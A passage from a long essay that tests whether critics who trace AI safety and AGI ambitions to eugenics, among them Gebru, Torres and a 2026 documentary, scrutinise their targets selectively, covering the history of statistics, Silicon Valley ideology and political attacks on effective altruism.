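
With these weights, the average *setosa* scores about 12.3 and the average *versicolor* about −21.5. The gap is ten times the typical spread within a species, compared with eight times for petal length alone. To classify a new flower, a botanist calculates its score and checks whether it is above or below the halfway point, −4.6. A flower with sepals of 5.1 by 3.5 cm and petals of 1.4 by 0.2 cm scores nearly 14, so it is a *setosa*. Fisher then used the third species to test a theory that *versicolor* had arisen as a hybrid of the other two.

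None of this mentions people, but the method's earlier uses help explain the choice of journal. Fisher opened the paper by noting that colleagues had already used the method, at his suggestion, on human jaws and on series of Egyptian skulls. Anthropologists who measured skulls wanted a good way to tell populations apart, and Fisher's method provided it.

Some features of the method suit that purpose. The user supplies the groups, and the method finds the formula that best separates them, whether or not the groups mean anything. With enough measurements and few enough cases, it can separate groups assigned by coin toss. It also reduces each group to an average and a spread, which is close to Galton's idea of a race. Anyone who applies it to racial categories will get a formula that appears to confirm them.

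But the method doesn't rank the groups. Reversing the sign of every weight puts *versicolor* at the top of the scale and leaves every classification unchanged. The method also contains no claim about heredity. In 1941 the economist David Durand applied it to consumer loan records to see what separated good borrowers from bad, and in 1968 the economist Edward Altman used it to predict which companies would go bankrupt.

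If a bank's past managers unfairly turned down Black applicants and the bank trains a classifier on their decisions, the classifier will learn to do the same, which can cause serious harm. Researchers in AI ethics have documented many such cases. The harm comes from the labels and from how the bank uses the score, and it would be just as bad if Fisher had published in a botany journal rather than a eugenics one. Some people who use machine learning today do share the skull-measurers' careless habit of taking categories as given, but people can fall into that habit without any influence from eugenics.

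Some teachers have stopped using the iris dataset because of Fisher's views. In 2020 three researchers released a substitute, with measurements of 344 Antarctic penguins from three species. Students run the same methods on the penguin data with equally good results.

Current AI systems owe more to early research on neural networks. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described networks of simplified nerve cells that could carry out logical operations, and in the late 1950s Frank Rosenblatt built a machine on similar principles that learned to recognise shapes. Fisher contributed too. Developers train a language model by adjusting it to give a higher probability to the words that actually come next in its training text. Statisticians call this maximum likelihood, a method Fisher named and developed. But Daniel Bernoulli had reasoned in a similar way in the eighteenth century, and Adrien-Marie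 Legendre and Carl Friedrich Gauss had fitted lines to astronomical data long before Galton compared the heights of parents and children. Others would probably have developed the mathematics of machine learning without the eugenicists, though perhaps a few decades later.

### *Ghost in the Machine*

Valerie Veatch takes a far less forgiving view of this history in *Ghost in the Machine*, a documentary that premiered at Sundance in January 2026, with a further premiere in September listed on ITVS's page for the film. Veatch began work on it after joining a group of artists who were testing OpenAI's video generator, Sora. According to anlen and Cizek's interview, *Valerie Veatch Connects AI and Eugenics in ‘Ghost in the Machine’*, she found racial stereotypes in the output and women who wore less each time she repeated a prompt. She reported this to OpenAI and concluded that the company did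 not care. She then paid for most of the film herself and built it from nearly forty Zoom interviews.

Veatch argues for a lineage that runs from Victorian eugenics through statistics and IQ testing to the microchip and the chatbot. One interviewee, Ezekiel Dixon-Román, explains that many of the models of Pearson and his fellow statisticians "emerged specifically out of eugenics" (Adams, 2026, *“Ghost in the Machine” Is a Documentary*). Another, Dan McQuillan of Goldsmiths, University of London, says that AI turns human life into data to rank and sort people. He insists in Goldsmiths' *AI’s deep political project revealed in new documentary* that the link to eugenics "is not metaphorical". The film's lineage includes the founders of technology companies, their billionaire funders and leading figures in AI safety.

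Early responses to the film were warm. Adams, writing for the festival that had chosen it, remarks that Pearson's and Shockley's bigotry is common knowledge and credits Veatch with drawing the connections. Ms.'s *The Masculinist and Eugenicist Origins of AI Are Writ Large* (2026) finds the link between AI and the eugenicists' "general intelligence" persuasive. It adds that eugenics relied on the same kinds of algorithms as much machine learning. That is true only in the loose sense that both, like weather forecasting, measure things and calculate with the results.

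Historians were arguing about Pearson long before Veatch made her film. Donald MacKenzie, in *Statistics in Britain, 1865–1930* (1981), gave the best evidence that eugenics shaped the mathematics itself. His main example is a quarrel between Pearson and his former assistant Udny Yule over how to measure association between things that people sort into categories. Suppose that 90 of 100 vaccinated smallpox patients survive, and 60 of 100 unvaccinated ones. Yule's measure multiplies the diagonals of the table and compares them:

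Q = (90 × 40 − 10 × 60) ÷ (90 × 40 + 10 × 60) ≈ 0.71

Pearson assumed instead that each category reflected an underlying continuous quantity with a bell-shaped distribution, and estimated the correlation between those quantities, about 0.57 here. Yule replied that patients who have died of smallpox are all equally dead. MacKenzie argues that Pearson needed the assumption for eugenics, because he wanted to compare the inheritance of intelligence, which teachers could only sort into grades, with that of height, which he could measure in inches.

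Eileen Magnello, who wrote the 1999 paper *The Non-correlation of Biometrics and Eugenics*, disagrees. She found that Pearson ran separate laboratories for biological statistics and eugenics and mostly used different methods in them. She also found that much of his early mathematics grew out of problems his friend, the zoologist Raphael Weldon, had met while measuring crabs and shrimps. If she is right, Dixon-Román's remark fits only some of Pearson's tools.

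Even if MacKenzie is right about Pearson's formula, which is the best case a historian can make for eugenics influencing a formula, today's classifiers mostly don't use it. A program that sorts emails or images into categories usually works with odds, the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it isn't. Yule's measure depends only on a ratio of odds, so such programs are closer to his approach than to Pearson's.

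The broader summary by anlen and Cizek, that people constructed the field of statistics to justify white supremacy, is historically wrong. Astronomers, insurers and census-takers had been doing statistics for generations before Galton. Adams's claim that AI remains purely theoretical is also wrong, since Veatch used an AI system to make some of the film's images.

Veatch also emphasizes how the field got its name. She shows the computer scientist John McCarthy recalling that he and his colleagues chose "artificial intelligence" to explain their work to possible funders. He did first use the term in a 1955 funding proposal for a summer workshop. But he also said he chose it to keep his distance from Wiener and cybernetics. A name chosen with funders in mind can still be meaningful, just as a grant application can describe real research.

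#### Shockley and Stanford

William Shockley shared the Nobel Prize for inventing the transistor and in 1956 opened the laboratory that brought silicon to what became Silicon Valley. In the film he proposes on television a "voluntary sterilization bonus plan", under which the government would pay people with low IQs to be sterilised, paying more for each point below 100. Scientific American's *Silicon Valley Is Reviving the Discredited and Discriminatory Idea of ‘Race Science’* lists him among the Nobel laureates who promoted discredited claims about race and intelligence.

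Shockley supplied the industry with people and know-how, but there is little sign that he passed on his eugenic views, and the dates count against it. Eight of his best engineers left in 1957 because they could not bear his management. They founded Fairchild Semiconductor, whose former employees later founded Intel and dozens of other firms. Shockley began his public campaign about race and intelligence in the mid-1960s, when these engineers had already been his competitors for years.

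Stanford University is a more promising place to look. Its first president, David Starr Jordan, was a prominent eugenicist, and Lewis Terman was a professor there when he adapted Binet's test. Terman's son Frederick, as dean of engineering, did as much as anyone to build the local electronics industry. Malcolm Harris tells this story in *Palo Alto* (2023). He sees the search for exceptional talent as a common thread, and traces it to Leland Stanford's method of picking out fast colts on his stock farm. Gebru was probably thinking of this background when she told the Truthdig audience that California was "the mecca of eugenics" in the twentieth century and that AI had always had eugenicist undertones. The link through people and institutions is solid, but it is harder to say what Frederick Terman inherited from his father's beliefs, since the programme he is famous for consisted of winning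 government contracts and encouraging his students to start companies.

### Defence contracts, communes and free markets

Those contracts came largely from the military. The Navy paid for Rosenblatt's learning machine. From 1962 the Pentagon's research agency, ARPA, funded the main AI laboratories at MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon. In the early 1960s missile and space programmes bought nearly all the integrated circuits that American firms could make. The historian Paul Edwards argues in *The Closed World* (1996) that Cold War planners wanted a world they could monitor and control from a screen, and that this aim influenced how researchers thought about computers and minds.

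Margaret O'Mara argues in *The Code* (2019) that because the federal government spent the money through universities and private contractors instead of building its own laboratories, the people who received it could easily believe they had succeeded without the government. This makes much of the industry's dislike of regulation easier to understand.

In their 1995 essay "The Californian Ideology", the British media theorists Richard Barbrook and Andy Cameron described the resulting outlook as an odd combination of the hippies' distrust of authority and the free-market enthusiasm of the Reagan years. The belief that computers would free individuals from big institutions united the two, since it meant nobody would have to choose between rebellion and getting rich. Barbrook and Cameron objected that public money had built the Californian economy, and that the Jeffersonian liberty the ideology's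 proponents admired had rested on slavery.

Fred Turner's later book *From Counterculture to Cyberculture* (2006) traces how the two halves met through Stewart Brand, who began publishing the *Whole Earth Catalog* in 1968 for young people moving to rural communes. These communards had given up on politics and hoped to change society through tools and a change of consciousness. Many read Wiener, and they took from him and other veterans of military research a picture of the world as a network of information that needed no one in charge. Brand's circle then helped found an early online community and shape *Wired* magazine. On Turner's account, the counterculture had less to overcome than Barbrook and Cameron supposed, because it had been borrowing from Cold War science all along.

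The demand for light regulation soon became policy. In 1996 John Perry Barlow, a Grateful Dead lyricist, published a declaration telling governments they had no authority in cyberspace. The following year the Clinton administration issued a framework for electronic commerce whose first principle was that the private sector should lead. An executive who asks Congress to let AI companies regulate themselves repeats a position that both main American parties accepted in the 1990s, before LessWrong or Effective Altruism existed.

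The Extropians were Californian libertarians of the same years, so they belong to this history as well as to the TESCREAL bundle. An interviewee in Tribune's *The Curious Sci-Fi Beliefs of the AI Tech Elite* (2025) credits them with establishing transhumanism in the state's technology culture. That culture may also have been unusually receptive to them because it already expected computers to set people free.

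Most start-ups fail, so a venture capital fund depends on the few that succeed enormously. A company with a 1% chance of returning a thousand times the investment returns ten times the stake on average, while one with an even chance of tripling the money returns only one and a half times. Investors who reason this way will prefer a huge, vague promise to a modest, well-defined one. Longtermists do the same arithmetic when they multiply a tiny probability by a vast future, but investors were doing it decades before Bostrom, and the likeness alone doesn't show that either group learned it from the other.

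Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, builds a theory on this preference. Ordinary hype about a new product ends when people try it and are disappointed. "Deep hype" attaches to promises so distant and grand that nobody can check them, which lets companies keep raising money. Belsunces Gonçalves argues that this serves the political programme of cyberlibertarianism, the belief that technology and free markets bring freedom and that democratic governments get in the way, and he describes longtermism as one strand of it. That description fits poorly with the many longtermists who want governments to regulate AI or stop companies from building AGI, though it suits investors who use the language of saving humanity to argue against government interference.

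### What AI executives write

These histories explain where a set of beliefs came from but don't show who in the industry now holds them. In *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, Pérez-Urbina (2025) addressed that question by searching what AI executives and investors publish for signs of an excessive and often uncritical trust in technology as the best answer to social problems. He sees the Californian Ideology as an earlier expression of this trust, and transhumanism and effective accelerationism as two of its recent forms. Torres treats the TESCREAL bundle as the root of the AGI race, but in Pérez-Urbina's account parts of the bundle are forms of an older and more common trust in technology.

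Pérez-Urbina began with 19 people: the chief executives and some of the technology chiefs of the leading AI companies and Nvidia, partners in venture firms that had backed OpenAI or Anthropic, and Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk. In March 2025 he searched for essays, opinion pieces and book chapters of at least 750 words that they had published since 2017, and found 32. He kept two by each of the seven who had written most on the subject: Altman, Andreessen, Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft, and the investors Vinod Khosla and Hemant Taneja.

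He then labelled individual sentences, marking those that call technology the engine of progress, for example, or dismiss a worry. He counted the labels per thousand words, gave some of them double weight, and subtracted the total against the doctrine from the total in favour. For instance, a 2,000-word essay with six sentences about technology driving progress (weight two) and four that overvalue efficiency (weight one) would add (3 × 2) + (2 × 1) = 8 points to the total in favour.

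The texts leaned moderately towards the doctrine on average, but varied widely by author. Andreessen's two pieces were almost entirely in favour, while Amodei's 2023 remarks on Anthropic's safety policy were strongly against. Ten of the 14 texts combined a promise of near-utopia with the claim that technology is the main or inevitable cause of progress. Thirteen acknowledged some risk, then proposed ways to manage it or explained it away. Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* acknowledged none.

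The scoring partly explains that last result. Proposing a technical remedy for a danger counts as evidence of belief in the doctrine, with double weight, so an executive who promised to test models for dangerous behaviour before releasing them would score as more of a believer. But a technical remedy is sometimes the right one, as with brakes on a train. Pérez-Urbina also had no comparison group, so we don't know how executives who sell drugs or aircraft would score. The sample excludes Musk and Demis Hassabis because neither had published anything long enough. Public essays also show what executives want readers to believe, which may differ from their actual motives.

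Five of the seven authors became more favourable to the doctrine between their earlier and later texts. In 2020 Pichai explained why Google thought governments should regulate AI, and in 2025 he wrote of a golden age of innovation. Pérez-Urbina connects the shift to the rush of investment after ChatGPT, competition with China and a new administration in Washington, but warns that some of it may reflect different audiences. An inherited worldview would be unlikely to change so much in five years. Market conditions and governments did change, so commercial and political calculation seems a more likely explanation.

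He also notes that 18 of the 19 did not sign the 2023 letter calling for a pause, and takes this as a sign that they disagreed with the safety movement. They didn't want to pause, but within about two months Altman, Amodei and Hassabis had signed the one-sentence statement on extinction, so at least some of them both refused to stop work and warned of disaster.

### Profit in Gebru and Torres's account

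Gebru and Torres know some of this history. DAIR's page about their paper links to an article by the mathematician Aubrey Clayton on how eugenics shaped statistics. He writes about Galton, Pearson and Fisher, whose methods are used throughout AI, including in the tools that AI ethics researchers use to measure discrimination. The page doesn't link to any history of the technology industry's commercial beliefs.

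In a 2025 newsletter quoted in Naked Capitalism's *Silicon Valley Ideologies as a Lens for Viewing Current Events* (2025), Torres writes that building AGI "was initially about utopia rather than profit", but that profit has since become a significant driver. Torres's encyclopedia entry likewise presents the ideologies as the root cause of the race to build AGI. Torres provides names, dates and a line of descent for the utopian motive but not for the profit motive, as if everybody already understood it.

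Gebru comes closer to giving commerce a history. At the Truthdig event she traced the present dangers of AI to "very old ideas of imperialism, colonization, centralization of power, maximizing profit", though she did not say whose ideas these were or how they reached the companies. She also explained why the bundle appeals to billionaires. Under it, humanity's future depends on their money and intelligence, and they need not give up their fortunes or treat their workers better. Her example was Musk, who could regard a racial discrimination case at his factory as minor compared with the fate of the species. This is a good account of why rich people might adopt an ideology and fund it. But it makes the ideology partly a product of their wealth, which is hard to reconcile with calling it the root cause.

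Many in the bundle hold that the universe is better the more value it contains, and that people matter as containers of that value. In the interview with Henwood, Torres saw "a kind of capitalist influence" in this view, since it resembles saying that more wealth is always better, whoever has it. The resemblance is real, but it doesn't establish influence, and the utilitarian philosophers who developed the view had their own arguments for it. Torres would need to show that one of them took the idea from economics or business.

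One can fairly defend leaving the profit motive unexplained, because a company that ignores profit will lose its investors whatever its managers believe. The earliest investments in AGI do need explaining, and so does light regulation. Drug companies want profits as much as AI companies do, but the law bars them from selling a medicine until they have shown a regulator that it is safe and effective. The belief that software should be treated differently came from particular people at a particular time, and a historian can trace it as easily as transhumanism.

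## What makes scrutiny selective, and whether the critique's is

Nobody can study every ideology in the technology industry, so unequal attention alone counts for little against Gebru and Torres. Scrutiny is selective when all of the following are true:

1. A critic applies a test to position A and counts the result against it.
2. Position B resembles A in every respect that matters to the test.
3. The critic either doesn't apply the test to B, or gets the same result and doesn't count it against B.
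4. The critic has no good reason for the difference.

At the Truthdig event, Torres illustrated the "robotic" thinking of Rationalists with a post in which Yudkowsky asked whether it is worse for one person to suffer fifty years of torture or for an unimaginably large number of people to feel a slight irritation in the eye. Yudkowsky thought the irritation was worse. Ten years earlier, the philosopher Alastair Norcross had argued in an academic journal that enough mild headaches are worse than one person's death. Anyone who adds up small harms across many people will reach conclusions like these. If the torture example discredits Rationalism, then Norcross and many other utilitarians in philosophy departments are discredited too. Brennan likewise objects that effective altruists and rationalists are not the only people who use repugnant thought experiments.

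Critics can be accused of selectivity in their choice of subject, the depth of their research or their conclusions. For example, a historian might write about how tobacco companies hid medical research and leave out brewers. The historian may have chosen the subject out of a dislike of smoking, but nothing in the book depends on what brewers did.

Suppose the historian covers both industries, but spends six years in the tobacco archives and a week on the brewers. The tobacco chapters may still be accurate. The difference in depth matters only if the historian compares the two industries, for instance by writing that tobacco executives lied more often than brewers did.

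Now suppose the historian finds that both industries hid research, and concludes that tobacco executives are unfit to advise on health but draws no such conclusion about brewers. The argument relies on a general rule that people who hide research are unfit to advise, so the historian must either apply the rule to brewers too or stop using it against tobacco executives. Only this inconsistency is a fault of inference, because choosing a subject involves no inference and thin research just leaves the historian with less evidence.

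The historian could be consistent by condemning both groups or neither. An inconsistent critic may also be right about the group they condemn.

### Bloor, Longino and Kelly

In *Knowledge and Social Imagery* (1976), David Bloor, a sociologist of science at Edinburgh, proposed the symmetry principle, under which historians should explain correct and mistaken beliefs by the same types of cause. They had often explained mistaken beliefs by social pressure and correct ones by the evidence. Donald MacKenzie, who trained in the same Edinburgh group, followed the principle when he looked for the aims behind Yule's statistics as well as Pearson's.

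Gebru's account of Yoshua Bengio doesn't meet this standard. At the Truthdig event she wondered whether scientists come to fear extinction because they want to feel important. She also mentioned that Bengio's brother, her former manager, holds the opposite view, and she praised Kyunghyun Cho for speaking up against "doomer" ideas. She suggested no social cause for either man's opinion. If vanity and well-connected friends can explain why someone believes in the danger, Bloor would have her look for similar influences on people who don't.

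But Bloor meant symmetry as a rule for explaining beliefs, and he thought well-supported science has social causes too, so on his view finding such a cause is no criticism. A critic who adopts his method therefore needs a further argument before counting a belief's social origin against it. Bloor also expected sociologists to explain their own beliefs in the same way, which would require Gebru and Torres to trace their own lineage.

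The philosopher Helen Longino is more concerned with how communities handle criticism. People who share an assumption have trouble noticing it, so in *The Fate of Knowledge* (2002) she sets four norms for a community whose findings deserve trust:

- It has public places for criticism.
- Its members change their views in response to criticism over time.
- It has shared standards to which critics can appeal.
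- It gives everyone's arguments a hearing, with some allowance for differences in expertise.

These norms give Gebru and Torres a good reason to examine AI safety. Silva and Oduro, drawing on research by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, describe the field as a dynamic but insular community that developed mainly outside universities. Outsiders are likely to notice assumptions that such a community has missed.

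The critics have to meet the same norms, and their record is mixed. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) warns that sceptics of AGI, including Gebru and Torres, risk treating their target as more uniform than it is. People disagree about what AGI means partly because they disagree about which abilities matter. Bristow and colleagues note that the critics also recognise how uncertain it is whether AI developers hold the bundle's views.

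The linguist Emily Bender, who co-wrote *Stochastic Parrots* with Gebru, shows none of that caution in her encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). She summarises the TESCREAL bundle as a set of ideologies that rank people by genetically endowed intelligence. Her summary doesn't distinguish an Extropian from someone who donates malaria nets, and it mentions none of the published objections. Longino's norms would require her at least to report them.

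Thomas Kelly's work concerns individual reasoners. His "Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization" (2008) discusses an experiment by the psychologists Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper. They showed 48 students, half of whom supported the death penalty and half of whom opposed it, two invented studies with opposite findings on whether it deters murder. Each side found more faults in the study that contradicted its view, and became more convinced of that view.

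Kelly argues that the students could have been reasonable at every step. It makes sense to look harder at a surprising result, and anyone who finds a real flaw in a study should give that study less weight. But the students' overall view of the evidence then depends on how hard they searched each study for flaws. People who know they have searched one side harder should be less confident in their conclusion.

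This applies to Torres's research in the Extropians' mailing list, whose archive is public, unlike the internal email of Google or a venture capital firm. Suppose one message in a thousand is racist in both the list and a company's email. A researcher who reads 10,000 Extropian messages and 500 company messages should expect to find about ten racist messages from the Extropians and probably none from the company. The ten would be real and worth reporting, but they wouldn't show that Extropians were more racist than executives. By Kelly's argument, Torres would have to either search comparable records or avoid the comparison.

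### The four positions compared

The table covers Gebru and Torres's joint paper and their separate articles and talks.

| Position | Does the critique cover it? | How deeply does it trace the history? | What does it conclude from the history? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety | Yes, mostly as a part of the bundle | To Galton, with names, dates, offices, grants and emails | The field serves a posthuman project, and its leading figures share some of the eugenicists' prejudices |
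| Accelerationism | Yes, mainly in one article by Torres | To the Extropians, and through them to Huxley; one sentence on Nick Land and nothing on Marinetti | It is a variant of the bundle and equally dangerous |
| The commercial industry | Yes, with much detail on its conduct | Founders and investors since about 2010; almost nothing on where its belief in light regulation came from | The bundle started the race to build AGI, and profit later joined in |
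| Machine learning | Only in passing | Remarks on "eugenicist undertones" and links to other people's histories | Nothing against the methods |

The row on accelerationism answers the complaint that Gebru and Torres attack only people who are cautious about AI, since Torres condemns accelerationists and longtermists on similar grounds. Torres told the Truthdig audience that reading about utopian movements that became violent helped turn them against longtermism. Their concern is that when people combine a vision of utopia with the belief that ends justify means, few means seem off limits. This test concerns what people believe now, regardless of where their ideas came from. It doesn't answer the complaints that Torres left out most of accelerationism's separate intellectual ancestors, or that the critics spare machine learning.

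### Reasons for looking harder at AI safety

One defence of the uneven treatment is that AI safety claims to act for humanity. Bristow and colleagues report the critics' objection that the field presents its priorities as impartial, although its members are mostly highly educated white men from affluent, secular backgrounds. When a small group says it is protecting everyone, other people have reason to ask who its members and funders are.

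AI safety's claim to act for the benefit of humanity is a good reason to scrutinize it, but others make the same claim. In the article on accelerationism, Torres quotes Andreessen's view that AI "may save" the world and Verdon's remark that he and effective altruists "both care about civilization and the benefit of all". OpenAI says its mission is to benefit all of humanity. The reason for scrutiny applies equally to them, and it hardly applies to a researcher who claims only to have found a better way of detecting when a model is lying.

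Another defence is that hardly anyone was examining the field's influence. Gebru said at the event that about ten years earlier, when Musk compared AI to the devil, many researchers laughed, and she could avoid people who thought as he did. By 2023 such people were funding some of the largest companies in her field. She was well placed to describe this change, which few outsiders had written about.

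The defence has weakened since, because nobody can now say that AI safety has escaped attention. DAIR's own reading list includes a *Politico* report on a $665 million gift to the Future of Life Institute from a single cryptocurrency tycoon, and Bristow and colleagues cite two more *Politico* investigations of the field's lobbying. But AI safety remains an important subject because its influence has also grown. In Silva and Oduro's count, it overtook AI ethics in 2025, with 1,282 accepted papers against 1,213.

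The critics can also point out that other scholars study the industry. Bender's article surveys much of this work. Latanya Sweeney showed in 2013 that online advertising linked names common among Black Americans to criminal records. Emily Denton and colleagues studied ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled pictures, and found that its creators had treated the crowd workers who did the labelling as interchangeable. It would be unreasonable to expect Gebru and Torres to repeat all this.

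In the summary of their encyclopedia entry, Torres says the framework concerns the "root causes" of the AGI race. Calling something a root cause ranks it above other causes, including investors' hopes of profit and the industry's freedom from regulation. Torres can rely on Margaret O'Mara or Fred Turner for the history of those other causes, but has to weigh that history before making the claim.

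### The methods the critics keep

The strongest evidence of selective scrutiny comes from the history of statistics. Committed eugenicists developed correlation and Fisher's classifier, whereas Galton's link to a present-day safety researcher is remote. Yet Gebru and Torres don't ask anyone to give up these methods.

Gebru knows this history and passes it on. In 2026 she shared extracts from *The gen AI Kool-Aid tastes like eugenics* (Pulliam-Moore, 2026), an article about Veatch's film. One extract mistakenly credits Pearson with developing logistic regression, a standard method for estimating the probability that something belongs to a category. Pierre-François Verhulst devised the logistic curve in the nineteenth century to describe population growth, Joseph Berkson adapted it to yes-or-no data in 1944, and David Cox developed the regression method in 1958. Correlation would have been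 a much better example of a method Pearson helped develop.

Silva and Oduro use a method that really does go back to Galton. They had a second language model repeat part of their classification and measured how far the two models agreed. Some agreement happens by chance, so they used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The models agreed 85% of the time on whether safety or ethics was a main concern of a paper. But most papers met this criterion, so the models would have agreed about 72% of the time by chance, and kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.46. Kappa was 0.91 for whether a paper named Black communities. The statistician Nigel Smeeton pointed out in 1985 that the earliest known statistic of this kind is in Galton's 1892 book on fingerprints. Silva and Oduro were right to use kappa regardless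 of who thought of it first, because it shows which of their labels readers can trust.

Gebru and Torres can reply that a method differs from a worldview. A formula has no aims, and people can use it to expose discrimination or to assist it. The leaders of a movement decide what to build and whom to fund, and they can pass on their attitudes along with their money. This difference justifies treating Bostrom's institute differently from Pearson's correlation.

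If Fisher's formula deserves to be judged by its results, so does the technical side of AI safety. Silva and Oduro found that 72% of safety papers were about interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), red-teaming (attacking a model to find its faults) or training models to behave as intended. Only 28 of the 2,182 papers were mainly about control, scheming, dangerous capabilities or biological risk. Most published safety research therefore consists of methods, and someone who has never heard of longtermism can check whether they work.

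The same problem affects Silva and Oduro's claim that eugenic roots explain why safety papers ignore race. They checked for race only in papers they had classed as safety or ethics, and left out about 61,000 others, most of them on general machine learning. Papers on training models faster may never name Black communities either. If so, the omission is common in technical research, and AI safety's ancestry adds nothing to the explanation. They could test this by coding a random sample of the other papers the same way.

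A better reply for the critics is that AGI, unlike correlation, depends on a particular idea, general intelligence, which eugenicists did much to shape. *The Problem with Intelligence* traces this inheritance more evenly than Gebru and Torres do. It connects the prestige of intelligence to the lack of diversity in technology companies and to hopes of mastering nature through AI. It also connects the habit of equating intelligence with dominance to fears of superintelligence. On this account, the industry and the people who fear its products have inherited the same idea, so any conclusion drawn from that inheritance should apply to both.

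Gebru and Torres avoid selective scrutiny when they recommend building tools for defined tasks, because that rule applies to everyone. But a researcher could follow it without knowing anything about the history of eugenics.

### How far the charge holds

The charge of selective scrutiny is weak for accelerationism, because Gebru and Torres cover the movement and condemn it as harshly as they condemn longtermism. The thin research on its other ancestors matters mainly for Torres's claim that the two camps are an inch apart on the ideological map. Someone who has studied mostly what the camps share should make that comparison tentatively.

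The charge of selective scrutiny is moderately strong in the case of the commercial industry. The critics do criticize the companies, and Gebru's complaints about underpaid workers and data taken without consent don't depend on intellectual ancestry. But the critics don't offer a history of the industry's own beliefs to compare with their history of the TESCREAL bundle. Torres adds in a summary that critics may call the framework "indispensable" for dealing with the harms of AI. Gebru's proposals to make companies disclose their data and pay workers properly suggest otherwise, since a legislator could adopt them without knowing anything about transhumanism.

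In the case of machine learning, the charge of selective scrutiny is strong against anyone who thinks eugenic ancestry is enough to discredit a position. That person would have even more reason to reject correlation than to reject AI safety. The charge is much weaker against someone who uses ancestry only to explain the aims and attitudes of particular people, because statistical methods don't have aims or attitudes.

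Whether the critique's scrutiny of AI safety is selective depends on the target. Gebru and Torres have good reasons to study the field's founders and donors closely, so the charge of selectivity is weak there. The charge is strong when critics extend the verdict to technical work, or to people who want AGI stopped and don't want a posthuman future. These critics would not dismiss a medical statistician because of Pearson, so they need a good reason to dismiss an interpretability researcher because of Bostrom.

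## Lineage arguments from accelerationists and against the critics

Accelerationists, investors and officials in the Trump administration also judge AI safety by its origins. They name Effective Altruism and many of the same donors as Gebru and Torres do. But while Torres sees this history as a reason to stop the race to build AGI, Trump's allies see it as a reason to ignore people who want to slow the race down. At least one contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum has responded to Gebru and Torres by tracing where the critics' own ideas came from.

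### The "Doomer Industrial Complex"

At a Paris summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance dismissed "hand-wringing about safety" and suggested that AI companies asking for regulation might want to crush future competitors, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. By November, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then Trump's AI czar, had gone further. He wrote that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of effective altruist billionaires had manufactured the public's distrust of AI, as Roytburg (2025) reports in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*.

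Sacks relied on Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of technology culture who has mapped hundreds of groups that want strict regulation of advanced AI or a moratorium. She traces much of their money to a few donors, who together have spent more than $1 billion on existential risk from AI. She is broadly right, since effective altruists paid for much of the field. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* describes how the Horizon Institute also helped them gain a foothold in government.

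Sacks's conclusion about public opinion is much weaker. He cited polling in which 83% of people in China, but only 39% in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, and he blamed "propaganda money" for Americans' doubts. But in the Ipsos survey with those figures, the share was 40% in Canada and 36% in the Netherlands, so American opinion looks ordinary for a rich Western country. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about Effective Altruism, told Roytburg that people mostly worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs. If the donors' money had shaped public opinion, people would presumably share the donors' fears.

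The attacks grew harsher in 2026. On 27 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he was directing his department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. In his announcement, which *Department of War* reproduces, he accused the company of hiding behind "the sanctimonious rhetoric of 'effective altruism'" and mocked its terms of service as "defective altruism". Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) traces the dispute to two uses the company would not allow, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Hegseth argued that the president and the public, not technology executives, should direct the armed forces, but his remarks about Effective Altruism added nothing to that argument.

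On 10 April, the day of the Molotov attack on Altman's home, Andreessen wrote that "proselytizers of an apocalypse cult" were morally and legally responsible for their followers' violence. According to Religion News Service, he attached a photograph of Charles Manson. The investor Garry Tan, in *From AI Doomerism to Molotov Cocktail*, called the attack "the predictable endpoint of an ideology backed by billions". The suspect had named Yudkowsky as an influence, so the intellectual link is real, but the suspect's parents and lawyer say he has a history of mental illness. The comparison with Manson fails mainly because Manson sent his followers to kill people, whereas Yudkowsky responded to the attack by insisting that "only law can prevent extinction".

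In September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives. Several chief executives then called for slower development. *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) reports that the Defense Department responded with the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", and that its under secretary Emil Michael said the push for AI safety came from "a deep-rooted ideology that is pretty dystopian". Later that month, according to *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026), a memo from an outside Trump political adviser reached the White House. It accused effective altruists of having "built the AI-doom pipeline" and of preferring "shrimp over families".

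Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of the defence software company Palantir, traced AI safety to Effective Altruism and treated Bankman-Fried's fraud as a warning about both, in an essay summarised in The Free Press Journal's *'Attempted Coup'*. A historian could check that claim of descent. Sankar also compared AI safety to Marxism-Leninism, according to Yáñez-Richards's *Qué es el altruismo eficaz, su nexo con la IA* (2026), but that comparison only claims a resemblance.

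One conservative attack closely resembles Gebru and Torres's. Dossier's *What Is Effective Altruism—and Why Is It Awful?* calls the movement a "secular cult" and complains that Peter Singer's way of valuing lives is close to eugenics. Torres also cites Singer and calls the movement religious.

Effective altruists have replied partly by disputing how their movement is portrayed. Zachary Robinson, who runs the Centre for Effective Altruism, points out in Khaleej Times' *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) that the movement has long given much more money to global health than to AI. Singer, in *La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz*, recalls that Turing was warning about intelligent machines in the 1950s. An *Economist* editorial, published as Hindustan Times' *Effective altruism is this century's biggest idea*, says that opponents find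 it easier "to play the nerd than the ball". The same editorial worries that people who claim to act for trillions of future lives could justify atrocities, and cites Lenin as a precedent. Unlike Sankar's comparison, this one rests on an argument about how people reason, so readers can assess it without deciding where effective altruists got their ideas.

### Do they trace their own side?

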